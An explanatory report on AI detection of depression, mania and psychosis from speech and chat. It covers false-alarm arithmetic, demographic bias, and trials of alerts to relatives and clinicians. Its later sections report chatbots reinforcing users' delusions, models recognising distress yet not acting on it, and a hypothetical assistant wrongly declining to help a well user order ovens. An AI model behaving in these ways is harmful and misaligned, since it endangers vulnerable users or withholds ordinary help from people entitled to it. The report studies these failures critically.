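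The researchers looked for disorganised speech, which had been about twice as severe at the start among those who later relapsed. Their model combined a clinician's rating of disorganisation with two measures that software took from the transcript: how complex the clauses were and how far the person used a formal, structured style. They compared this with a model of "clinical intuition", built from sex, education, cannabis use and how well the person was coping with work and social life.

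The speech model did much better. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations fit the same data, was 79.5, favouring the speech model by about 80 to 1. It does not measure how many relapses the model would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The researchers had also chosen disorganisation because it differed between those of the same 68 people who relapsed and those who stayed well, which gave the speech model an advantage. With only 12 relapses, a few different outcomes could have changed the result, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

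The model's task also differs from a voice assistant's. The model uses one recording from the start of treatment to estimate who is likely to relapse within a year, which could help a clinic decide whom to see more often. An assistant would have to detect that a relapse was beginning this week. To test that, researchers would need to record people repeatedly while they were well, continue until some relapsed, and check whether their speech had changed beforehand. He and colleagues call for prospective research of this kind.

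### Illness, or an ordinary explanation

Someone speaking loudly and rapidly at midnight might be manic, but they might also have just watched their team win, have had four drinks, or always talk like that. Researchers have tested very few of these other explanations.

Excitement is the most obvious alternative explanation for speech that sounds manic. The Danish studies used a standard set of measurements known to be particularly good at classifying emotions, so those measurements would probably also pick up ordinary excitement. The researchers did not compare manic speech with excited speech from people who were well. They tested whether models could detect days of raised activity from the voice, and the personal models reached an AUC of 0.61. Mania, unlike excitement, lasts for days, so software could wait to see whether a pattern persists, but this would leave less time in which a warning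 could help.

Tiredness is hard to distinguish from mania because lack of sleep is itself a sign of mania. In the 2021 study, personal models recognised days after less than six hours' sleep with an AUC of only 0.59, and the general model did no better than chance, so the software was not simply detecting lack of sleep. But the study did not test whether the software would flag mania in a new parent who had slept badly for a month.

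Medication is a more serious problem, because most of the patients in these studies take it and most of the healthy volunteers do not. Antipsychotic drugs can slow people down and flatten their expression, so software may learn to recognise the treatment rather than the illness. De Boer and colleagues found no significant link between their acoustic measurements and either the dose or the type of antipsychotic. This is somewhat reassuring, but comparing one drug with another cannot show how the patients would have sounded without any. Melshin and colleagues included both treated and untreated people and say they cannot separate the effects of illness from those of medication. Dalal and colleagues came closest to avoiding the problem, since their patients had typically taken only about two days' worth of medication when they were recorded.

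In a home, a detector that had learned to recognize the effects of medication on speech would flag patients who were taking their tablets. It would stop flagging them when they stopped taking the tablets, just as their risk of relapse rose.

The effect of intoxication remains largely untested. Zaher and colleagues found no study that compared bipolar disorder with mood states caused by drugs or alcohol, or with attention-deficit disorder. Dalal and colleagues excluded anyone with recent drug or alcohol dependence. This reduces confounding in the study, but a voice assistant cannot exclude users who have been drinking or taking drugs.

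Researchers have also paid little attention to accent. Melshin and colleagues recorded only people who preferred English in daily life. A study by He and colleagues found larger errors in French and Chinese than in Spanish, German or Dutch, but its sites also differed in how ill the patients were and what they talked about, so language may not explain the difference. Because models have failed in new languages, they may also fail for people who speak with the rhythm of another language, though this is a guess that has yet to be tested.

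A personal baseline is best at accounting for habitual ways of speaking, which can include vocabulary. One study in the review by Zaher and colleagues linked mania to heavy use of religious terms, so a general model might treat a devout user's everyday speech as a symptom. A personal baseline would at least reflect that she has talked about God every day for years.

### Known patients and unknown cases

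Almost all of this research starts with people who have already been diagnosed. Researchers have tested whether software can detect when a bipolar patient is manic, rate the severity of a patient's psychotic symptoms, and distinguish patients from healthy volunteers by their speech. They have not tested whether an assistant can find people in the general public who are manic or psychotic and do not know it.

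Comparing patients with healthy volunteers does not test how well a model would screen the public, because it leaves out most of the public. The healthy volunteers in Utrecht had no current or past mental illness. Households include people with anxiety, grief, hearing loss, dementia and untreated depression, any of whom might pause for longer or speak in a flatter voice. A model trained only to distinguish people with schizophrenia from such volunteers has not learned how to classify these other people.

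The Danish attempt by Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues to identify bipolar disorder itself shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Their software separated patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.76. But they had also recorded 21 of the patients' siblings and children, none of whom had a mood or psychotic disorder. The software separated these relatives from the healthy group almost as well, with an AUC of 0.72, and barely distinguished them from the patients, with an AUC of 0.52.

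The relatives may share an inherited trait that affects the voice, since they have a higher than average risk of mood disorders. Another possible explanation is that the healthy group, who were blood donors, differed from the families of psychiatric patients in ways unrelated to illness. In either case, a detector built on this comparison could misclassify healthy relatives of people with bipolar disorder as having the disorder themselves.

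Finding psychosis before anyone has diagnosed it is harder still. Melshin and colleagues' patient group included 17 people at high risk of psychosis, only two of whom developed it in the following year. A network that classed all 17 as patients would have been marked correct on every one, but a warning of approaching psychosis would have been wrong for 15 of them, at least for that year. *Towards a scalable approach to assess speech organization across the psychosis-spectrum* showed that speech could be collected and analysed online from two fairly large groups, and named a study of people at high risk or in a first episode as the next step.

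A test of screening for mania or psychosis could use the same design as one for depression, but it would have to be much larger because few people are manic or psychotic at any one time. That rarity also means a larger share of flags would be false alarms. A useful test of monitoring for people who already have a diagnosis and want to be monitored could be much smaller, but it would need to follow them from one episode to the next.

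## How many flags would be wrong, and for whom

A voice detector could perform exactly as well in people's homes as it did in a study, and its flags would still be wrong far more often, because fewer of the people it checked would be ill. The formula for positive predictive value shows how much the base rate matters:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

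The top of the fraction is the share of all users whom the system flags correctly. The bottom adds those it flags by mistake.

Kintsugi's voice model has a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* puts the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. At that rate, 860 of 10,000 users would be depressed. The model would flag 613 of them and miss 247. It would also flag 2,422 of the 9,140 users who were not depressed. In total, the assistant would flag three in ten users, and only one flag in five would be right.

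In the study, 69.3% of flags were right, because just over 45% of the volunteers had screened positive on the questionnaire. The base rate was similarly high in the research that Maran and colleagues reviewed, where nearly half of the participants were depressed and the average share of flags that were right ranged from 64% to 81%. If 8.6% of the people screened were depressed, only about one flag in three would be right, even with the best average results in their review.

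A useless test can seem to work if many people in the sample have the condition. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) tried to detect depressive symptoms in 316 pregnant women from their voices and data about their neighbourhoods. The model's flags were right 56.3% of the time, but 55.8% of the women had screened positive, so flagging women at random would have done about as well. The researchers calculated that in a population where 12% are depressed, only 12.2% of the flags would be right.

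The calculation for 10,000 users optimistically assumes that the Kintsugi model would work as well on short commands as on the study's recordings and would give a result for every user.

Mania is much rarer, and no study has tested its detection in the general public, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 users are manic, and that the software has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would correctly flag 8 people and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. For even half of the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise to 99.92%.

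### Checking the same people every week

An assistant that hears its users every day could test them repeatedly. If it used the Kintsugi model once a week and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 71% of the users who were well at least once within four weeks, and more than 97% within twelve weeks. Even a detector with 99% specificity, used weekly, would wrongly flag 41% of them at least once in a year.

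Yeh and colleagues found that the features software uses to detect depression are entangled with the speaker's identity, so errors are unlikely to be independent from week to week. In the extreme case, the assistant would flag the same 2,422 well people every week and no others. Fewer people would ever receive a false flag, but those who did would keep receiving them. Their relatives might take a fifth alert as confirmation of the first four, even though it added no new evidence.

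This matters for one obvious remedy, waiting for several flags in a row. The table compares it with some others, using the same 10,000 users.

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Depressed users missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice check | 613 | 2,422 | 247 | 20% |
| One voice check with a stricter threshold | 279 | 457 | 581 | 38% |
| Three flags in a row, if errors are independent | 312 | 170 | 548 | 65% |
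| Three flags in a row, if errors always repeat | 613 | 2,422 | 247 | 20% |
| Voice check, then the PHQ-9 for those flagged | 521 | 363 | 339 | 59% |
| PHQ-9 for everyone, with no voice check | 731 | 1,371 | 129 | 35% |

The stricter threshold raises specificity to 95% but lowers sensitivity to an estimated 32%, assuming the scores of depressed and other users form two bell curves of equal width. It would be a poor choice for a product meant to find undetected illness, since it would miss about two-thirds of depressed users. Mazur and colleagues suggest that clinics might want to move the threshold the other way, to catch more patients.

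A second-stage questionnaire does better. Wiley and colleagues cite pooled research in which the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity and specificity of 85% each against a diagnostic interview. If everyone the voice check flagged then answered the PHQ-9 truthfully, false flags would fall from 2,422 to 363. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because Kintsugi trained its model to predict PHQ-9 scores, so the two tests are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

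Asking all 10,000 users the nine questions would find 210 more depressed people than using the voice check first, but it would also wrongly flag 1,008 more people who aren't depressed. The voice check mainly saves people from answering questions, though the assistant would still have to question about 3,000 of the 10,000.

For mania, changing who is monitored could help more than changing the software. Suppose an assistant listened only to people with bipolar disorder who had asked it to, and that 3% of them were manic at the time, matching the share of recordings made during mania in the larger Danish study of phone calls. With the assumed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, about 20% of flags would be right, compared with less than 1% among the general public. But the personal models in the Danish study missed 58% of manic recordings and wrongly flagged a quarter of the others. At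 those error rates, only about 5% of flags would be right.

### Men, women and older people

The Kintsugi model made different mistakes for different groups. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which are wider for groups with fewer people.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% (71.4–76.5) | 68.9% (66.2–71.4) |
| Men | 59.3% (54.0–64.4) | 83.9% (80.8–86.7) |
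| Under 60 | 71.9% (69.5–74.2) | 71.8% (69.6–73.9) |
| 60 and over | 63.4% (54.3–71.9) | 86.8% (81.6–91.0) |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% (60.7–73.7) | 77.5% (72.8–81.8) |
| Black or African American | 72.4% (64.0–79.8) | 75.9% (69.3–81.7) |
| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3% (72.6–86.6) | 68.6% (60.1–76.3) |
| White | 70.7% (67.7–73.5) | 72.8% (70.0–75.4) |

The model wrongly flagged 31% of the women and 16% of the men who were not depressed. It missed 26% of the depressed women and 41% of the depressed men.

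The average of sensitivity and specificity hides this difference between the sexes, because it is about 71.5% for both. That suggests the model separates depressed speakers from others about equally well in each sex but gives men lower scores overall. Mazur and colleagues note that only 27% of the people in the training data were men, and that such software may learn to associate a masculine voice with not being depressed, because depression is less common among men. A separate threshold for each sex could even out the errors, but the assistant would need to know the speaker's sex.

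Older people show a similar pattern to men, although the sensitivity estimate for them is very uncertain. The differences between ethnic groups are less clear because all of the intervals overlap, and with this many comparisons some gaps will arise by chance. The ten-point gap in sensitivity between Hispanic and white participants is most worth checking in a larger study.

Other systems differ in which sex they assess more accurately. Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, reported a top accuracy of 91.67% for Brazilian women and 80% for men, after training on 67 women and 19 men. Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, found fewer errors for men, but they tested only 30 men and 24 women. When Wiley and colleagues applied a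 later Kintsugi model to recorded interviews, it did slightly better for men, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A company would therefore need to test its own product on each group, because the group with more errors could differ from one system to another.

Some researchers report no demographic problem. *Multimodal machine learning for video based single question mental health assessment* reports consistent performance across age, gender and ethnicity for a model that used words as well as tone. In *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression*, which used Vietnamese and Japanese recordings, adjusting for age and sex changed the AUC by no more than 0.003. These findings are encouraging, but an unchanged AUC does not rule out unequal false alarms. A model can rank people equally well within two groups and still wrongly flag one group twice as often,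 as the Kintsugi figures show.

### Accents, disabilities and children

Someone speaking a second language may pause to find a word, hesitate and talk slowly. Mazur and colleagues list all three as signs of depression, along with more frequent stuttering. A person who stutters, or whose speech is slow after a stroke, could therefore trigger a flag whatever their mood. The Kintsugi study did not record medical conditions that affect the voice, so nobody can calculate from it how often this happens. Otani and colleagues excluded smokers and people with dementia, chronic respiratory disease or a recent cold, all of whom use voice assistants.

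Evidence on accent is also mostly indirect. *ParaCalib* (2026), a paper on a depression model, warns that accent, dialect and culture can affect predictions. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* notes that voice biomarkers carry information about race, accent and language background. A detector could rely on this information instead of signs of the condition, but neither paper measures how many more false flags speakers with a particular accent would receive.

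Identifying a speaker's accent and adjusting for it would be unreliable with the systems tested in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026). In the test, five synthetic voices with different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 usually named the country in the passage, and it identified each speaker's accent correctly in at most one of 15 attempts. One of Alibaba's models recognised Indian, Australian and French accents most of the time, but almost never a Nigerian or Mandarin one.

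The concern about neurodivergent people is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Some autistic people speak in an even tone, which software could mistake for the flat voice of depression, and people with attention-deficit disorder may change subject in ways that resemble mania. The problem is better documented for deaf people. Psychiatric Times' *The Importance of Improving Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Competency in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) warns that language deprivation, meaning too little access to language, can look like psychosis in a psychiatric examination. If clinicians can make that mistake face to face, software trained on their ratings may repeat it.

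Age creates difficulties for both older and younger people. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) found that speech models were worse at detecting depression in people with cognitive impairment, such as dementia. Kintsugi tested only adults. Of the depression studies described in *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, only one was of adolescents, and it recorded 63 of them talking with a parent. A company could exempt children from checks, but the assistant would have to recognise them. When Bartelds and colleagues had older adult voices read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 did not estimate an adult age in any of 40 attempts. It might also mistake a grandfather reading a picture book aloud for a child.

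Whether a flag is wrong can depend on which questionnaire it is checked against. Kintsugi made its core work open source after closing its business, and Wiley and colleagues applied the released model to pregnant women. It did no better than chance at predicting scores on the PHQ-8, with an AUC of 0.51, but reached 0.645 for a modified questionnaire on depression around childbirth. The PHQ-8 includes questions about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy changes even without depression. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

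### What general AI models add

In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, the general model GPT-OSS read transcripts of primary care visits and reached an AUC of 0.774. ZI Mannheim's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* describes how ten language models and 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, rated 100 possible symptoms in simulated psychiatric interviews about depression, mania and schizophrenia. The two best models averaged 72% accuracy and the clinicians 68%, according to the science news service idw (2026). The models had only transcripts, while the clinicians could watch the recordings.

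Such results are also hard to interpret without the base rate. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues tested 11 language models on interviews with 373 people, of whom 77.7% were at high risk of psychosis. *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that some models were about 80% accurate. A program that labelled every participant high-risk would have been 77.7% accurate.

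In September 2026, researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale University reported results for a system that also takes in sound and video. GeekWeek's *AI coraz lepiej radzi sobie z psychiatrią. Wyniki na poziomie lekarzy* describes the system, which combines Qwen3-Omni, a general model from Alibaba, with the researchers' own software. It considered patients' words, voices and behavior, and could combine observations from several visits and explain its assessment in writing. The researchers compared it with teams of psychiatrists on ten criteria, including mood, manner of speaking, delusions, suicidal thoughts and coherence of thinking. It made mistakes on some criteria, such as appearance and subtle movements, but its overall assessments were close to the psychiatrists'.

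The recordings showed standardized patients, people who act out prepared clinical cases. The comparison is fair because everyone assesses the same performance, but an actor may portray the symptoms of schizophrenia more clearly than a real patient would show them. The conditions GeekWeek names are schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder. Success with such cases does not show how often the system would find illness in a healthy person who was tired or annoyed, and that rate determines most of the false flags in a home.

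Live voice assistants have done much worse at acting on distress in a speaker's voice. Bartelds and colleagues had four systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play an emergency dispatcher phoning back a caller who was crying but said everything was fine. Every system ended the call in all five attempts. Yet when the researchers played the opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four systems could usually tell crying from calm speech. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, labelled the calm version distressed 15 times out of 20. These were repeated runs of a single synthetic clip, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for real users.

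The researchers also told the systems to pay attention to tone and not just words. This changed the outcome of only one of the 20 calls with the crying caller. The instruction had more effect when the systems played a bank employee checking a transfer. They escalated 15 of 20 transfers authorised in a frightened voice, but they also failed to approve 4 of 20 authorised calmly, all of which they had approved without the instruction. So a prompt can work rather like a lower threshold, catching more real cases and raising more false alarms, but a developer cannot set it as precisely. Google has since released a newer live model, and each new version would need its own test.

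A general model's most useful addition may be the ability to ask a follow-up question. It could run the second stage itself, and the user could explain that they have a cold or have just come back from a funeral. But a model can recognise a problem and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models in written crisis conversations. In 35.3% of the cases where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step that clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service.

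### How much error each response could bear

Whether one correct flag in five is acceptable depends on what the assistant does next. Estevez and colleagues use a formula that makes the trade-off explicit:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × share of people missed) + (cost of a false alarm × share of people wrongly flagged)

If missing a depressed person and wrongly flagging someone who is well are equally bad, the Kintsugi model is worse than flagging no one, because it makes 2,669 errors among the 10,000 users instead of 860. It becomes worth using only if a missed case is at least about four times as bad as a false flag. For the assumed mania detector, the ratio is about 125. Estevez and colleagues recommend giving more weight to missed cases in clinical use, which is reasonable where a patient can get help, but at home a correct flag prevents no harm if it doesn't lead to help.

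The limits that follow are judgements, and users might set them differently. If the assistant only makes its tone slightly gentler, four false flags for every correct one would probably be acceptable, because a well person loses little. Asking about someone's late-night purchases is more intrusive, and a person whose normal voice triggers the detector would be asked every week. A suggestion to seek help should be right more often than one time in five, unless the assistant offers a questionnaire first, since a false flag would then take up a few minutes of most people's time.

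Before an assistant contacts a relative, its flags should at least be right more often than wrong. A single voice check for depression could meet that standard only with a very strict threshold. By the same bell-curve estimate, a specificity of 99% would make 55% of flags right but find only 13% of depressed users. Human reviewers could remove some false flags first, but one round of checks on 10,000 people would give them 3,035 cases, or about 250 hours of work at five minutes each.

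Any limit on the rate of wrong flags should apply to each group separately. Otherwise a company could meet it on average while flagging women who are well twice as often as men who are well.

Sending an emergency service to someone's home based on their voice would require far more accuracy than any of these systems has shown. Suppose that nine in ten alerts must be right and that, as in the mania example, the software catches 8 of the 10 affected people in every 10,000. Its false alarms would then have to stay below one per 10,000 well people. To show this with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to test the software on more than 30,000 well people with no false alarms.

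## What happens after a flag: does adapting or alerting help?

The clearest test of whether responding to flags helps people would be a randomised trial in which software assessed everyone but responded to only half of those it flagged. No such trial of a voice assistant appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that answer typed messages and from bipolar patients who rated their own mood on a phone.

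### Adapting to depression, mania or psychosis

To adapt its replies safely, an assistant would first have to know which illness the speaker has. A depressed person might benefit from encouragement to ring a friend or begin a small job they have been putting off. A manic person may already have started several large projects, and the same encouragement could lead them to lose their savings. If they wanted to send a resignation letter, it would be safer to mention the risks and offer to hold the letter until morning. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) includes test scenarios of this kind. In one, a simulated manic user plans sudden career changes or large bets, and the test is whether the chatbot helps with the plan or suggests safeguards and medical advice.

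When someone has psychosis, clinicians try to acknowledge the person's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls this "non-collusive empathy". Clinicians question the belief only cautiously, because a blunt contradiction can make the person defensive and end the conversation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of a reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the user's fear seriously but states firmly that no aircraft can do this. It also offers a grounding exercise and suggests talking to a friend or a professional. The reply is about 350 words long, so a voice assistant would need more than two minutes to read it aloud, and a terrified person might not listen that long.

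In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 junior doctors and psychologists played patients with depression, psychosis or an adjustment disorder (a strong reaction to a stressful event). They rated ChatGPT above 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but found its replies less appropriate in the psychosis scenario. Actual patients might react differently to the replies.

### Calming a delusion or feeding it

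*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had set off a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and a chatbot appeared to have reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A single case cannot show how ill he would have become without the chatbot, but it shows that an assistant can make a clinician's job harder.

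After updating GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations than with GPT-4o. In an automated test, 92% of the updated model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

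For *DelusionEval*, an independent test, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. They gave newer models the conversation up to a certain message and had another model judge the next reply. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, appeared in 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's.

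That comparison overstates GPT-5.4's improvement, because the researchers chose passages in which the original chatbots behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, on the same passages, its rate was 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is the fairer measure of progress, and it is still large. Other companies' models did not all do as well, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.1%.

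Long conversations made some behaviour worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had estimated that its models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but it used different conversations and its own definition of reliability. An assistant that remembers months of conversation with its owner could have a longer history than either test used.

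Aquilina and colleagues came closest to testing whether a flag improves the reply. They created 30 fictional users, based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions, and had a language model play them in 16-turn conversations. Each user became more distressed and ended by talking about self-harm or harming someone else. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion.

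Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. The smaller models could recognise the distress when asked but often failed to act on it. In the final stage, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested outside help in 37.2% of its replies to users without a delusion and in 8.3% of its replies to equally distressed users with one. Most of the live voice systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested had the same gap between recognising distress and acting on it.

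The researchers then had four open models assess the user before each reply, much as an assistant with a detector would. Assessing distress made harmful replies less common when the user had no delusion, but not when the user had one. The models confirmed delusions significantly less often only when they checked for a delusion and then wrote themselves advice on how to respond. Advice without a check did not lead the models to suggest outside help more often. A flag can therefore improve a reply if it identifies the right problem and comes with instructions. But OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that contained delusions, so it would often have replied without a useful flag.

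The extra step made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in preliminary checks, because they already responded safely to nearly all the simulated users. A company with a strong language model might therefore gain more by improving its ordinary replies than by adding a detector. Simulated users can't show whether a better reply shortens an episode. *SimAI* (2026) ran prolonged conversations with 42 simulated users and found failures like those experts had found by role-play, but it leaves open whether the results would hold for real patients.

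A reply that sounds responsible can still reinforce a delusion. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one rater wrote that GPT-5 had "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". An assistant that only softened its voice could have the same fault, because it might still agree with the delusion in a gentler tone.

All of these tests relied on what users typed, so they do not show that inferring illness from tone would help. Case studies of therapy recordings in *CBT-Audio* (2026) suggest that hearing the patient improves models' estimates of distress most when the delivery does not match the words. In *ParaBridge* (2026), a speech model that had largely ignored safety-relevant vocal cues, such as a child's voice, adapted its replies to them after training on about 1,000 examples. Neither study measured whether the speakers benefited.

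### When the user is well

Suppose a woman is up at one in the morning, talking fast, because a bank has just agreed to lend her money for a bakery. Her voice assistant wrongly infers that she is manic. It answers slowly, asks how she has been sleeping and declines to help her order ovens. She doesn't get the help she wanted and may feel insulted.

Such mistakes could be common. In tests by Aquilina and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly classed 62% of messages from distressed users without a delusion as delusional. If a company told that model to challenge every delusion it detected, the model would argue with many people who were upset about something real. Developers have good reason to watch for spiritual delusions, which drew the most harmful replies in the study, but they could end up challenging ordinary believers too.

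Greater caution can also make an assistant colder. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe, but in a sample of exchanges, Claude scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions. The users in those exchanges were supposed to be ill, and a dismissive reply is even harder to justify when someone is well and has just had a bad day.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its crisis figures that its system will wrongly flag some people. The harm from these errors is hard to judge because none of these chatbot studies followed well people whom an assistant had treated as ill. A developer can limit the harm by choosing changes that are harmless when the flag is wrong. Offering to save a large order as a draft until morning would suit the baker whether or not she was manic, and she could still send it at once.

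### Alerting a person the user has chosen

In May 2026 OpenAI began to introduce Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults who use ChatGPT, which it describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose Daniel wants his sister Ruth to know if he is in danger. He nominates her in his settings, where he can name only one person. Ruth receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature stays off unless she accepts within a week.

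Months later, Daniel tells ChatGPT that he wants to hurt himself. Automated monitoring flags the conversation as a possible serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells Daniel that it may notify Ruth, encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to begin. A small trained team then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they agree the concern may be serious, Ruth gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

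The message tells Ruth that Daniel "may be going through a difficult time" and asks her to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The alert includes the general reason it was sent but no details or transcripts of the chat. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises Ruth to ask him plainly whether he is thinking about suicide, to listen, and to help him find more support. If he may be in immediate danger, she should call emergency services or a helpline. She can leave the role at any time, and he can remove her.

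The announced trigger for an alert is talk of self-harm, not tone of voice. The guidance for contacts describes the trigger more narrowly, as talk of suicide. Under either description, a manic user who felt wonderful while emptying a bank account would not set off an alert, and neither would a depressed user who sounded flat but asked only for the weather.

OpenAI's announcement cites expert guidance that social connection protects people from suicide. That is a good reason to try the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature works. Neither the announcement nor the guidance reports how many alerts have been sent, how many were justified or what happened afterwards.

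An outside test of ChatGPT's related alerts for parents was discouraging. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes how Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses media for children, had testers pose as teenagers and raise suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Their 450 prompts triggered only two alerts, although psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of them called for a crisis resource such as a helpline. A prompt can call for a helpline without justifying a message to a parent, so the system did not necessarily miss 249 alerts. But in a separate test with more than a dozen new accounts, conversations on these subjects lasted up to an hour without triggering an alert.

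OpenAI disputes the findings. It told the outlet that much of the testing took place before it had fully launched its family controls, and that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The dispute concerns alerts for teenagers, and Trusted Contact may work better. Still, the test shows that families cannot assume nothing is wrong because they haven't received an alert.

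OpenAI's published rates give an idea of how many people such a feature might affect. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these rates come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates are based on the content of conversations, not on diagnoses, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

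Human review is feasible partly because explicit talk of suicide is rare. If 1% of those 800 million users nominated a contact and showed signs of suicidal planning at the same rate as other users, reviewers would have about 12,000 cases a week. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for 25 people. A voice check for depression with the error rates of Kintsugi's model would flag about 2.4 million of the same users and need some 5,000 reviewers, who would have to judge from a recording of a tired-sounding voice, without an alarming message to read.

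### Alerting a clinician

Clinicians can do more than most relatives, and researchers have tested their involvement in randomised trials. Maria Faurholt-Jepsen, whose group also analysed patients' phone calls for signs of mania, led four of the trials in Denmark. In the first three, patients with bipolar disorder rated their mood, sleep, activity and other signs every day on a phone. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

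*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) covers the first trial, MONARCA I. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (2019) covers the second, MONARCA II. *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the third, RADMIS, which followed people who had just left hospital. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, March 2026) describes SmartBipolar.

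| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | Monitoring with clinical feedback, or ordinary use of a smartphone, for 6 months | No significant difference in depression or mania |
| MONARCA II | 129 | Monitoring with clinical feedback, or standard treatment, for 9 months | No significant difference in depression or mania |
| RADMIS | 98 | Monitoring with clinical feedback plus standard treatment, or standard treatment alone, for 6 months | No significant difference in the rate or length of readmissions |
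| SmartBipolar | 201 | Monitoring and therapy exercises with clinical feedback, the same without feedback, or monitoring alone, for 6 months | No difference in mood instability |

SmartBipolar is the trial most relevant to alerts. All participants used monitoring, so the trial could test whether clinician feedback added any benefit, and it found no sign of one. RADMIS estimated almost no effect on readmissions, but this is weak evidence of no effect because the uncertainty range ran from roughly halving the rate to nearly doubling it.

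There were some hints of benefit and harm. In MONARCA II, monitored patients had a lower risk of manic episodes but a higher risk of depressive ones. RADMIS does not support one possible explanation, that daily questions made people dwell on feeling low, because its monitored patients ruminated less than the others and were no more depressed. They also had slightly higher mania scores, the opposite of the MONARCA II pattern, so chance may explain some of these differences. Monitored patients in both trials reported less stress, which matters to them even if their symptoms did not change. But they knew they were receiving extra attention, and this alone could have affected their answers.

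*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) combined the first three Danish trials with two others in bipolar disorder. Mania scores were 0.16 standard deviations lower with monitoring, a small difference that could be due to chance, and monitoring had no clear effect on depression. The review found too little evidence to judge whether monitoring prevents relapse.

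Another trial, of an American app called LiveWell, had more encouraging results. LiveWell teaches people to manage their sleep, routine and medication as well as to record symptoms. MDedge's *Self-management app may boost quality of life* reports that users had fewer depressive symptoms and a better quality of life than people receiving usual care. The teaching may have helped more than the monitoring did.

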